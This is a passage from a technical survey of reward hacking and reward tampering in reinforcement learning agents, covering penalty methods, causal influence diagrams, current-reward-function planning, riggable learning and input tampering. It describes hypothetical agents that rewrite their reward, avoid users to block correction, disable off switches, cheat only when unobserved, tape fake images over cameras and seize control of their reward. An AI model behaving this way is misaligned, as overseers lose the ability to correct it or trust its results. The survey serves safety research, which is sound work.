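Carey tested the method on three simulated tasks. Quantilisers always beat the agents that maximized the stated reward. On a task with a hopping robot, the quantiliser that used the top 1 percent also did much better than plain imitation, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, a car in a valley and a pinball game. The guarantee held only in the pinball game.

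A common approach is to subtract from the reward a penalty for departing from a trusted reference policy. In training language models, the penalty is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of how much more likely the new policy makes its actions than the reference policy does. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes comparing how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there.

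They call the stated reward a proxy and assume that it has a correlation r with the true reward in the states the reference policy visits. They define reward hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that leaves the true reward lower than under the reference policy. For example, average speed is a good proxy for traffic flow among human drivers, but self-driving cars trained on it blocked the on-ramps, which kept the highway fast and left other cars waiting indefinitely.

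Their theorem limits the damage:

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) · χ²)].

The gains are in standard deviations under the reference policy. The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how far the new policy's visits depart from the reference policy's. The square root caps how much the policy can gain from the part of the proxy that is unrelated to the true reward. With r = 0.8 and χ² = 0.25, the square root is 0.3, so a proxy gain of 0.4 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.125. If the policy goes somewhere the reference policy never goes, χ² is infinite.

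One of the five test environments closely resembles the shower. A robot waters tomatoes, and its proxy reward also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear watered. In another, a program gives insulin to simulated diabetes patients, and the proxy puts too much weight on cost. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs.

| Policy | Tomatoes | Insulin (thousands) |
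|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 5.86 | −72.6 |
| Trained on proxy, no penalty | 2.35 | −599.0 |
| χ² penalty on actions | 6.24 | −74.8 |
| χ² penalty on visits to states and actions | 9.17 | −47.6 |

The insulin results show why it matters which states a policy visits. Giving slightly less insulin each time is a small change in the actions, but it eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a language model that gives a single reply, but may not be for agents that act over many steps. The results use the penalty strength that worked best, which would be hard for designers to choose if they can't measure the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) reports that policies trained against an adversarially chosen reward have better worst-case performance.

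All of this depends on the reference policy being trustworthy. In practice, it is often a learned imitation of people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows how that can go wrong with an ideal imitator that, like AIXI, gives more weight to shorter programs.

One program might predict that people will go on behaving as they always have. Another might make the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and from then on predict whatever actions earn the most reward. Both fit people's past behavior equally well. If the second program is 50 bits longer, the imitator still gives it at least 2⁻⁵⁰ of the first one's weight. An agent could therefore wait for the event and then maximize reward for the rest of its life, with a total KL divergence from the imitator of only about 50 bits. It might do so by seizing control of its reward,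 even if the people it imitates never would.

More training data barely helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues consider current systems too weak to show this failure in full. When they trained a language model with a penalty for departing from its original version, the result was bad but not catastrophic. As a remedy, they propose an imitator that asks for help when uncertain, but they had no practical version to test.

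### Limiting capability

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask what happens if designers commit in advance to an imperfect objective and a very capable agent optimises it fully. In one example of tampering, a coding agent runs an electricity grid, and its reward depends on the number of outages and on passing simulated safety tests. The agent loosens the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes.

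They prove a lower limit on how much information about the designers' preferences a safe objective must contain. The limit is the product of two numbers. One grows as safe outcomes become rarer, and the other is 1 divided by the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome. The designers need many safe alternatives because most of the outcomes they might specify will turn out to be impossible.

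Marklund and colleagues suggest that this could mean millions or billions of terabytes, but the result depends heavily on the inputs. The formula gives only about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, if the safety threshold is 0.5, optimising an arbitrary objective yields a value of about 0.01, and the chance of achieving a given outcome is one in a million. Their much larger figure applies only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare. The main theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, although they extend it to groups of outcomes with the same value.

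Their other main result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, is more hopeful. Even when designers can convey very little about their preferences, some combination of objective and optimisation level does better than a policy chosen without any information. The proof uses a KL penalty for diverging from such uninformed policies, which are harmless because they are incompetent. The proof doesn't show how to find the right level. Marklund and colleagues name two practical ways to limit capability, staying close to a reference policy and stopping training early, and note that both also limit how useful the system can be.

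These methods differ from impact penalties, which Laidlaw and colleagues list as a separate approach. A penalty for departing from a reference policy depends on how unusual the agent's behaviour is, not on how much it changes the world. If the demonstrators always knock over a vase, a robot that stays close to their policy may do the same without being penalised, whereas an impact penalty could count the broken vase. A strange but harmless detour is penalised under the reference policy but may not be under an impact penalty. Rewriting one number in a reward program is highly unusual, but it may change very little else in the world.

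## An agent that can edit its reward function

The corrupt reward model is poorly suited to an agent that can rewrite its reward program. In their 2021 paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues instead ask which such agents have a reason to change their reward function.

In this model, the reward function has parameters Θₜ that can change at every time step. The observed reward in state Sₜ is R(Sₜ; Θₜ), and the intended reward is R(Sₜ; Θ*), where Θ* are the parameters the designers want. Both the agent's actions and the user's corrections can change Θₜ.

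The designers expect Θₜ to match Θ* as long as certain conditions hold, such as the agent leaving the program alone and not avoiding the user. The agent tampers if it causes one of these conditions to fail. An ordinary MDP doesn't include these conditions or mark any part of the state as the reward function, so nobody can tell from an MDP alone whether an agent is tampering.

### Rocks and diamonds with an editable reward

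The example is another grid of rocks and diamonds, this time with one diamond and two rocks. At every step the agent receives

reward = θ_diamond · (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock · (rocks in the goal area).

Each parameter is either +1 or −1 and has its own tile in the grid. When the agent steps on that tile, the parameter's sign flips. A user stands on another tile. Whenever the agent steps there, the user sets the parameters to their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks.

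At the start, the parameters are reversed, so the agent earns reward for rocks and loses it for diamonds. The user stands next to the agent's starting square, and the agent has to walk around the user to avoid having the parameters corrected.

A standard agent maximizes whatever reward it receives, so its best plan is to set both parameters to +1 and push everything into the goal area. It then observes a reward of 1 + 2 = 3 per step, while the intended reward is 1 − 2 = −1.

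### Causal influence diagrams

In a grid this small, the best plan is easy to work out by hand. For larger problems, Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of what can affect what. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for rewards and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means that one thing may directly affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

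An effect is an instrumental goal if the agent can bring it about and it leads to more reward. Both conditions require a path of arrows in the causal diagram, so if no path runs from a decision through X to a reward, influencing X is not an instrumental goal.

Two kinds of path lead to reward in the diagram for the standard agent:

- A₁ → S₂ → R₂. The agent's first action moves a diamond, and the new state brings a reward.
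- A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂. The agent's first action changes the reward function, and the new function gives a different reward.

The second path means that tampering may be an instrumental goal. A diagram can rule out an instrumental goal but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow means only that an effect is possible. If the reward function already gave the maximum reward in every state, the path through Θ₂ would still be there, but the agent would gain nothing by using it.

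The rule comes from a theorem by Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*. They say that an agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy and some alternative decision d,

E[U with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U].

Here U is the agent's total reward, and everything that doesn't depend on X stays as it was under the agent's actual decision. For diagrams with a single decision, they proved that the incentive can exist only if a path runs from the decision through X to a reward. They also proved that every diagram with such a path has at least one model in which the incentive exists, so no sharper rule can be based on the graph alone.

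One example is a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so the system may have a reason to manipulate opinions. The designers can remove that reason by instead rewarding the system for clicks predicted by a separate model trained on the user's original preferences.

The method requires knowing the causal structure, and it can't show how strong an incentive is. It also covers only effects that the agent uses to get reward, so if an optimal policy always changed X as a by-product, the diagram wouldn't flag it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes incentives from intentions. An incentive concerns whether optimal policies would benefit or suffer from control over a variable, while an intention concerns why an agent chose its policy.

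### Judging the future by the current reward function

Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to run into reward function tampering, while designing Gödel machines, theoretical programs that can rewrite any part of their own code. His solution was to have the agent judge every possible future by the reward function it has now. Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimisation. An agent choosing an action at time k replaces

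Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ) with Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ).

The sums run over all future time steps t. The agent can't influence Θₖ, because that function is already in place when it acts.

This removes the standard agent's reason to tamper. Under the starting parameters, a goal area with the two rocks and the diamond is worth 2 − 1 = 1, and one with only the rocks is worth 2. Flipping the diamond parameter changes neither value, because the agent still judges the result by the old parameters.

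If the reward function changes at step 5, the agent will use the new one from then on and may spend the rest of the episode undoing its earlier work. Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to handle this time-inconsistency (TI).

A *TI-considering* agent considers that its future self may have a different objective. It plans backwards from the last step, working out what it would do later under each possible reward function. If it avoids the user, it will later gather both rocks, which earns 2 per step under its current reward function. If it meets the user, it will later gather the diamond, which earns −1 under its current function. It therefore walks around the user and keeps the wrong reward function.

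A *TI-ignoring* agent plans as if it will always pursue its current objective. It expects to gather the rocks whether or not it meets the user, so it sees no benefit in a detour. It steps on the user's tile, the user corrects the parameters, and at the next step the agent plans to gather the diamond instead.

The table gives the reward per step once each agent has finished moving things around.

| Agent | In the goal area | Observed reward | Intended reward |
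|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Diamond and both rocks | 3 | −1 |
| TI-considering | Both rocks | 2 | −2 |
| TI-ignoring | Diamond | 1 | 1 |

The TI-considering agent does even worse than the standard agent by the intended measure, although it never edits the parameters. It avoids the user, which still counts as tampering because it blocks a correction.

The TI-ignoring agent accepts correction but has no incentive to seek it. It does the right thing here partly because the user is on its route. If the user stood in a far corner, the agent would gather the rocks.

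Which kind is better depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let people change it. Earlier work mostly aimed to preserve the function. In 2011 Hibbard proved that an agent that judges changes to itself by its present utility function will not choose to change that function. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) found that, among agents able to modify themselves, only those that anticipate the consequences perform well. These results are reassuring if the original function is right, but even then such agents only tend to preserve it. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) includes simulations in which such an agent fails to preserve its reward function.

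### What the argument assumes

The claim about TI-considering agents is that their only instrumental goal for the reward function is to preserve it. This depends on three assumptions, each of which corresponds to arrows missing from the diagram:

- **The reward function is private.** It affects the world only through the agent's actions. This fails if others can inspect it. An agent might then change its reward function to convince a potential partner that it will cooperate.
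- **The reward function is uninformative.** It reveals nothing about how the world will respond to the agent's actions. This fails if, for example, the user's reaction to a modification would teach the agent something useful. The agent might then modify the function to see what happens.
- **The reward is state-based.** It depends on the state of the task and not on which reward function is in place at the time. This would fail if the designers added a bonus for running the latest version of the reward program, because the agent could then earn reward by installing an "update" of its own.

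For TI-ignoring agents, the first and third assumptions are enough to ensure that the agent has no instrumental goal at all for the reward function. Everitt and colleagues accept that real systems may not fully satisfy the assumptions, but argue that designers who know them can judge each case.

None of this prevents input tampering.

### Putting the idea into practice

An agent can plan with its current reward function only if it can find out what reward that function would give in an imagined state. Most reinforcement learning agents can't do this, because they only receive a numerical reward after each step.

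In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter describe a small experiment with a similar grid, where the agent could change the reward by pushing words around. The reward function initially favoured diamonds. They gave one agent separate estimates of future value for rocks and for diamonds, and it followed whichever estimate matched the current reward function. A standard agent quickly learned to tamper and collected more reward. The agent with two estimates didn't tamper and was much better at collecting diamonds.

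This method works because the designers know that the reward can only ever concern rocks or diamonds. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, propose a method that has to learn what the current objective is. The agent learns a model of its reward and an estimate of long-term value. When a new experience brings a reward that the model didn't predict, the agent carries out a test before learning from it:

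1. It makes two copies of itself and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without it.
2. It uses its present reward model and value estimate, which stay fixed during the test, to score how each copy would behave.
3. It keeps the experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other.

Suppose the agent has learned to gather diamonds and then finds a switch that sets the reward for each rock to 10. A copy of the agent that learns from this experience starts collecting rocks. The current reward model still rates rocks as bad, so the agent discards the experience.

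Opryshko and colleagues tested the method on this task, three other gridworlds and three simulated robots. In all seven, it did about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, while ordinary learners exploited the faulty reward. It also did better than a penalty for departing from a trusted policy could have in the rocks-and-diamonds task. In each of 10 runs, they found no penalty strength that would favour the ideal policy over both the trusted policy and the tampering one.

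The method needs some initial experience that contains no tampering. Without it, the method did no better than an ordinary learner in the one task where this was tried. Much of the protection seems to come from this initial experience. When the agent kept its initial reward model and skipped the test, it matched the ideal agent in five of the seven tasks, but it failed badly where the model had errors. On the robot tasks, the full method took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long to train as an ordinary learner.

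The timing of the comparison also matters. A simpler version that compared the agent before and after each learning step didn't reliably prevent hacking. By the time the agent's behaviour changed, its value estimate already favoured the new behaviour.

Opryshko and colleagues warn that a poor initial reward model can entrench bad preferences, which is also a weakness of the TI-considering agent. If the agent had first learned to value rocks, a reward corrected by the user would have to pass the same test as a reward from a faulty switch, and it might fail.

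### Learning what the user wants

An agent that ignores time inconsistency (TI) doesn't plan for corrections, while a TI-considering agent resists them. Everitt and colleagues also describe two designs for agents that expect to learn more about their objective and have no reason to steer what they learn.

In *direct learning*, the agent tries to maximize the intended reward itself, R(Sₜ; Θ*). It doesn't know Θ*, but the user provides data about it, such as instructions, demonstrations or corrections. The agent can't change Θ*, because Θ* is a fact about what the user wants. In the grid, a direct learning agent that trusts the user goes to the user as soon as possible, because it will do better once it knows what to gather.

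In the second design, the agent maximizes a *counterfactual reward function*, the one that would have resulted if it had followed some fixed, safe policy. Suppose the safe policy is to walk to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would then have set the parameters to favour diamonds, so it gathers the diamond. The agent gains nothing by flipping a parameter, since that wouldn't change what would have happened under the safe policy.

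In both designs, the user's data or the actual reward function can affect reward only through the agent's own later actions. The agent's only reason to influence the data or the function is therefore to make it more informative. Designers usually want this, but it can be harmful, since an agent might forcefully interrogate the user to learn more about their preferences.

Each design also requires something that is hard to supply. Direct learning needs two probability distributions:

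- P(Θ*), what the agent believes about the user's wishes at the start.
- P(data | Θ*, state, action), how likely the user is to provide each piece of data, given those wishes and what the agent has done.

The designers have to specify the second distribution, because the agent never observes Θ* and so can't learn it from experience. A common choice is to assume that the user acts roughly rationally, so that better actions are more likely. But that assumption doesn't hold for data that the agent has tampered with. For example, if the agent has forged a message in favour of rocks, it should give the message no weight, but under this assumption it would treat the message as the user's opinion. A wrong distribution can also lead the agent to ignore a genuine correction.

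The counterfactual design doesn't need this distribution if the agent can learn how the user's behaviour and the reward function respond to events. Instead, it needs a safe policy and a good prediction of what would have happened under that policy. The agent may ignore a real correction if the user wouldn't have made it under the safe policy. For example, a correction may have no effect if the user noticed the danger only because of something the agent did.

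Both designs can require a lot of computation, but unlike the TI-ignoring agent, they can prepare for several possible objectives, which may also make them more careful about side effects. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the approaches. The agent would plan for what it may learn, but ignore the possibility that someone will change the learning process itself. If the learning went wrong, the user could replace it with a fixed reward function, and the agent would have no reason to resist.

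### Riggable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, analyse the same problem in different terms. They describe a learning process as a rule that takes everything the agent has done and observed, and gives a probability for each possible reward function. They then define two properties:

- A process is **unriggable** if the average reward function the agent expects to end up with is the same whatever it does.
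- A process is **uninfluenceable** if the right reward function is a fact about the environment and the agent simply finds out what it is. In symbols, P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h), where h is the agent's history and the sum runs over the possible environments μ.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes are influenceable. In one example, a child asks one parent for career advice and adopts the answer as a reward function. Becoming a banker earns a reward of 10, and becoming a doctor earns 1.

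If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either one reveals the same fact. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can determine the career by choosing whom to ask.

In the remaining case, each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The process is then unriggable, since the chance of "banker" is one half whomever the child asks, but still influenceable. In a world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the right answer depends on which parent the child asks, so no fact about the world alone determines it.

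An agent can exploit a reward-learning process even when the process is unriggable. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent will play chess as white or black, and its reward function favours the side it plays. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions. Each function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap the agent earns reward when its opponent wins, so it can lose on purpose, which is much easier than winning.

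The 2021 paper describes an uninfluenceable process as one whose expected output doesn't depend on the agent's actions. By Armstrong and colleagues' definitions, that is only the weaker property, and the chess example has it. The paper's two designs are still safe from this problem because they also have the stronger property. The two frameworks are otherwise close, and one can be translated into the other. The main difference is that Everitt and colleagues separate the data about the user's wishes from the rest of the state.

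Armstrong and colleagues tested the career example in a small grid. The agent could walk to either parent and then to a pile of money or a stethoscope, with a penalty of 0.1 per step. They compared an ordinary agent with a counterfactual one, which treated whatever career the mother would have named as the right one. The table scores both agents by the mother's answer.

| What the agents know about the answers | What the ordinary agent does | Reward it expects | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
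|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All combinations are equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first row, the ordinary agent wastes steps asking a question whose answer it already knows, because only hearing the answer makes "banker" its official objective. In the second, it avoids the question because its objective stays an even mixture of the two careers until it asks, so the money still counts for half of 10.

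A riggable process can lead an agent to accept a guaranteed loss. If asking the mother carried an extra penalty of 1 under both reward functions, a child who knew the parents' answers would still ask her, to get 10 − 1 = 9 as a banker instead of 1 as a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues proved that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts such a loss.

Their remedy is the counterfactual design, which they explain with an envelope. An agent that has to maximize whatever reward function someone will put in an envelope an hour from now can write its own function and put it there. The counterfactual design instead has the agent maximize the function that someone would have put there if the agent had never been switched on, so writing its own achieves nothing.

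This approach limits flexibility. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process people can modify while it is running will "almost certainly be riggable", so the designers have to decide many things in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent.

### When the user's wishes change

In both frameworks, the agent should leave the right objective alone. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask what happens when people's preferences change and an AI system can influence them.

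One option is to judge everything by the person's initial preferences, which is close to using the current reward function throughout. Carroll and colleagues show that this can lock people into those preferences. In their example, Bob has become a conspiracy theorist and wants to see more conspiracy content. A system that serves his initial preferences will keep showing it to him, and if he loses interest by chance, it will draw him back in.

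The same objective can also push people away from their initial preferences. Derek dreams of being a poet but would hate the life if he had it. A system that serves his initial wish encourages him to become a poet and remain one, even though every step is worth −10 by his new preferences. The change in Derek's preferences is a by-product of the plan, not a means to reward, so it would not show up in a causal influence diagram.

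The counterfactual approach would judge outcomes by the preferences a person would have had if the system had done nothing. This avoids locking Bob in if he would have changed his mind anyway, but it doesn't help Derek. It also rules out systems that improve people's judgment, as a good teacher might. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives. Each either risked unwanted influence or was so cautious that doing nothing was often the only acceptable action.

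### What ordinary algorithms do

The designs so far are mostly ideal agents. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) studied a related question, asking which common learning algorithms learn to avoid interference that changes the agent's chosen action, for example when a supervisor steps in.

The answer depends on how the algorithm estimates the value of an action. Q-learning adds the reward r it has just received to the discounted value of the best action in the next state s′:

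r + γ · maxₐ Q(s′, a).

Q-learning updates its estimates using the maximum value over the next actions. This assumes that the agent will be free to take the best action, so Q-learning ignores future interference. Sarsa, another standard method, replaces the maximum with the value of a particular next action. "Empirical" Sarsa uses the action that actually happens, so its estimates reflect the interference, while "virtual" Sarsa uses the action the agent would have chosen, so its estimates don't. Evolution strategies, which try out many policies and favour those with the highest total reward, adapt to every kind of interference.

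Langlois and Everitt compared the algorithms on three tasks. In the first, a supervisor might stop the agent unless the agent disabled an off switch. In the second, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions would be random. In the third, the agent could do a task in a simulation or for real, and could exploit a flaw in the reward in either. If it chose the real task, a supervisor first tested its policy in the simulation and aborted the real task if the agent exploited the flaw there.

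| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? | Task with a supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes | Tries to cheat on the real task and gets caught |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes | Tries to cheat on the real task and gets caught |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No | Cheats in the simulation, where nobody intervenes |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No | Behaves well when tested, then cheats on the real task |

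An algorithm that leaves the off switch alone also fails to avoid the whisky, so there is a trade-off between accepting correction and guarding against accidents. In the task with a supervisor, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa earn the least reward, but Langlois and Everitt consider them arguably the most desirable because they make the flaw in the reward obvious.

Based on these results, Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may be naturally TI-ignoring and some versions of Sarsa naturally TI-considering. But the experiments changed the agents' actions, not their reward functions, and ordinary Q-learning still learns from whatever reward it receives. In Opryshko and colleagues' version of rocks and diamonds, a deep Q-learning agent learned to use the switch and collect rocks.

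## An agent that can falsify what its reward function sees

Planning with the current reward function removes an agent's reason to rewrite the program that computes its reward, but not its reason to feed that program false observations, which is called input tampering. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that exploits a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination. The car earns the reward for arriving without making the trip, even though its reward function is correct and unchanged.

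Researchers have already made a neural network classify a Stop sign as a speed limit of 45 by putting tape on the sign in a particular pattern. Everitt and colleagues imagine a factory robot that sticks coloured tape around the building until the network that computes its reward reports every box in its correct place. In a real case, an agent that was supposed to grasp an object placed its hand so that it only looked, to a non-expert, as if it was holding the object.

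### Pictures taped to the camera

Everitt and colleagues model the problem with another grid of rocks and diamonds. A camera shows the agent's own tile and the eight around it, and the reward function counts the rocks and diamonds that appear in the goal area. Two special tiles let the agent alter the image. Each visit to the first adds a fake diamond to one of the nine tiles in view, and each visit to the second adds a fake rock. Like pictures taped in front of the lens, the fakes hide whatever is really there and move with the agent.

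The best plan is to cover all nine tiles with fake diamonds and then walk to the goal area. If two of the tiles in view there belong to the goal area, the observed reward is 2 per step, although the area is empty and the intended reward is 0. Pushing the grid's only real diamond into the goal area would earn 1 per step, as long as the agent stayed close enough for the camera to show it.

### No clean line between the sensor and the world

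The camera image is Oₜ = O(Sₜ; Θᴼₜ), where Sₜ is the position of everything in the grid and Θᴼₜ represents the pictures on the lens. The agent receives the reward R(Oₜ). The causal influence diagram contains the path A₁ → Θᴼ₂ → O₂ → R₂, from the agent's first action through the pictures to the reward, so input tampering may be an instrumental goal.

The remedy for reward function tampering is hard to apply here, although the two problems look similar. The agent would have to judge the future by what the camera would show if the camera's present condition never changed. Designers can give an agent its current reward function only because that function is usually a program on a nearby computer. They have no program that computes the camera image from the true state of the world, and the relation between the two is highly complex and mostly outside their control.

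It is also unclear what the agent should hold fixed. In the grid, the pictures are a separate part of the state because the designers labelled them that way. A real robot's camera image also changes when the robot turns its head, even if nothing in the room moves. A rule against changing the relation between the room and the image would forbid the robot from tampering by turning towards a blank wall to avoid seeing a mess, but it would also forbid turning towards the next shelf it has to dust.

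A robot can corrupt a sensor just by running in a particular way, without a separate act such as taping over a lens. Opryshko and colleagues based one of their robot simulations on the fact that hard impacts can disrupt the motion sensors of legged robots. To model this fault, they gave the robot a bonus of 10 times its total contact force whenever that force exceeded 400 and the robot moved forward faster than 3.5, in the simulator's units. A standard learner trained with this bonus earned less of the true reward than one trained without it.

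*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) defines interference by comparing actions instead of separating the sensor from the world. An assistant's action interferes with observation if another available action would have given the person a more informative signal about the state. For example, a robot interferes if it points its camera at the wall when it could have pointed it at the room. The definition doesn't depend on the robot's reason, so it also seems to cover a robot that faces the wall to paint it.

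### Shared and separate cameras

An agent that shares a camera with its reward function has some reason not to falsify the image, because it needs the camera to find its way and every picture it tapes up hides part of the view. This protection is weak, since in the grid the agent can explore first, memorise the route to the goal area and only then cover the lens.

Even this reason disappears when the agent and its reward function have separate sensors. Suppose a cleaning robot's reward function gets its input from a ceiling camera, while the robot steers by its own camera. The robot can tape a picture of a clean floor over the ceiling camera and still see where it is going. The delusion box gives Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent a similar freedom.

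### Rewards computed from the whole history

The reward function in the grid is easy to fool because it uses only one image at a time. It could use the whole history of the agent's actions and observations, a remedy that Everitt and colleagues also consider. The history shows that the agent stepped on the tile that adds fake diamonds and that a diamond then followed it around the grid, so the reward function could exclude that diamond.

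It is easy to prove that a suitable reward function exists. Given any fixed policy that does the task without tampering, the reward can be 1 if every action in the history is the one this policy would have chosen, and 0 otherwise. An agent that maximizes this reward will follow the policy, so it won't tamper.

The proof is of little practical use because it starts from a policy that already solves the problem. Designers who could write down such a policy wouldn't need reinforcement learning to find it. Without one, they can't list the good histories either. With four possible moves, an episode of 20 steps has about a trillion possible sequences of actions, before counting the observations. The reward function would have to infer from each history what is probably true of the world, such as which diamonds are real and where they are, and an agent that plans well already has to do this.

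### Rewards computed from the agent's beliefs

Hibbard's model-based utility functions score the state of the world according to a predictive model that the agent learns of its environment. Hibbard illustrates this with two dogs that are out of sight and silent. Hibbard therefore believes that they are resting in the kitchen, and judges from this belief that they are reasonably happy. Someone who cares about the dogs in this way has a reason to avoid being deluded about them.

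In the version by Everitt and colleagues, the planning algorithm changes by only one term. The agent estimates the present state from its history, simulates the future under each possible policy, and picks the policy with the highest total. An ordinary agent adds up the rewards for the images it expects to receive, and a belief-based agent adds up the rewards for the states it expects to bring about:

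Σ R(Oₖ) becomes Σ R(Sₖ).

An agent considering the plan to use taped pictures predicts that its images will show two diamonds in the goal area when the area actually contains none. The plan is therefore worth 2 per step to the ordinary agent and 0 to the belief-based one.

A predictive model alone is not enough. Many agents learn to predict their reward signal along with everything else. Once such an agent has experienced the effect of the pictures, an accurate model will predict a high reward for taping up more of them.

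Everitt and Hutter give a short proof of the main idea. They divide the state into the condition of the sensors and an inner part x, such as the position on a chessboard. If the utility u depends only on x, the value of an action is

V(a) = Σₓ B(x | a) · u(x),

where B(x | a) is the probability the agent gives to x after action a. The condition of the sensors has dropped out, so the agent gains nothing by altering them. If altering the sensors can change the utility by at most a small amount ε, the agent will sacrifice at most ε of real value in order to tamper.

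They also suggest constructing such a function by scoring each small piece of the state's description separately and adding up the scores, so that tampering with only a few pieces makes little difference to the total. This works only if the designers care equally about roughly equal parts of the world, and if the agent's description is laid out similarly to the world itself.

An agent with belief-based rewards can also have a positive reason to keep its sensors working. In one of Hibbard's two worked examples, the world contains a variable that is either true or false. It takes a new random value every four steps and keeps it in between. The agent earns 1 each time it correctly predicts the next value, and it can replace its view of the variable with anything it likes. If it watches honestly, it is sure of three predictions out of four and has to guess the other, so it averages

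(1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875.

If it replaces its view, it has to guess every time and averages 0.5.

In Hibbard's other example, the agent has to match a variable it never observes directly and must infer from two others. The three variables follow a regular pattern, with a 1 percent chance of a disruption at each step. Over about 70 steps without looking, the chance of at least one disruption is about one half, so the agent does better if it keeps observing.

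This reason holds only if the world is partly unpredictable. In a fully deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model can work out the future without its sensors, so it would lose nothing by falsifying them, though it would still gain nothing. Hibbard also acknowledges that two examples don't prove that any broad class of agents will avoid self-delusion.

### Tampering with the predictive model

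An agent whose reward depends on its beliefs can tamper with those beliefs. If it is rewarded at each future step for what it believes at that step, it could alter its predictive model so that it mistakes the pictures for diamonds, or erase its memory of having taped them up. Everitt and colleagues compare this to the experience machine, Robert Nozick's thought experiment in which people can choose to believe that the world is perfect. An agent with an impact penalty may similarly have a reason to alter its model so that its impact appears smaller.

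Everitt and colleagues avoid this in the same way as reward function tampering, by having the agent evaluate the future with the model it has now. If Mₜ is the model at time t, an agent choosing an action at time k replaces

Σ R(state at t, as believed under Mₜ) with Σ R(state at t, as predicted by Mₖ).

If the present model is accurate, it predicts that altering the model will not put any diamonds in the goal area. Hibbard makes a similar point about drug addiction. His world model predicts that becoming an addict would destroy any concern for health and family, which would be a bad outcome by his present motives.

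An agent that plans with its present model can still learn a better one. It can't use the old model to foresee whether a new one would predict better. As Hibbard points out, it has to learn the better model from its past actions and observations. Such improvements are therefore part of ordinary learning, and the agent doesn't have to choose them.

Everitt and colleagues note that the distinction between considering and ignoring time-inconsistency (TI) also applies to an agent's beliefs. A TI-considering agent may therefore try to preserve its present model. If that model mistakes pictures for diamonds, the agent might resist a correction because it would expect its future self to neglect what it now takes to be valuable diamonds. A TI-ignoring agent has no reason to resist the correction, but it also has no reason to protect its model from accidents.

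The incentive to falsify observations or beliefs therefore disappears only under certain conditions:

- **The agent evaluates the future with its present model.** To have no reason even to preserve that model, it must also ignore the effect of later changes to it.
- **Observations and beliefs affect the world only through the agent's own actions.** This fails if, for example, a guard watches the same camera feed, because the agent might tape up a picture to mislead the guard.
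- **The reward function scores the right things in the model.** It has to count the diamonds that the agent believes are real, and not the pictures.

Under these conditions, the agent may still have a reason to make its observations more informative.

The argument treats the predictive model and the program that chooses actions as a single agent. In practice, a program that searches for actions with high predicted reward often finds ones that exploit errors in the model and fail in the real world. Everitt and colleagues consider this less dangerous than other kinds of tampering, since it usually makes the agent ineffective.

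### Reading the agent's beliefs

A belief-based reward function has to find the diamonds in the agent's model. This is easy in a grid where the designers have named every variable. But a neural network may represent its beliefs in a form that people can't interpret, and the form may change as the network learns. It may also mix facts about the camera with facts about the room, so the problem of separating the sensor from the world comes up again inside the model.

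Hibbard proposed defining the utility function with specifications, such as a description of a person and what it means for that person to be healthy. A program would match these to structures in the agent's learned model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps exploring. Hibbard acknowledges in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that if the model is wrong, the utility will be wrong too. In the 2013 note on wireheading, he argued that inaccurate models also cause much simpler failures, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. This reply doesn't cover an agent whose model is accurate but whose reward function misreads it, and such an agent could pursue the wrong thing very competently.

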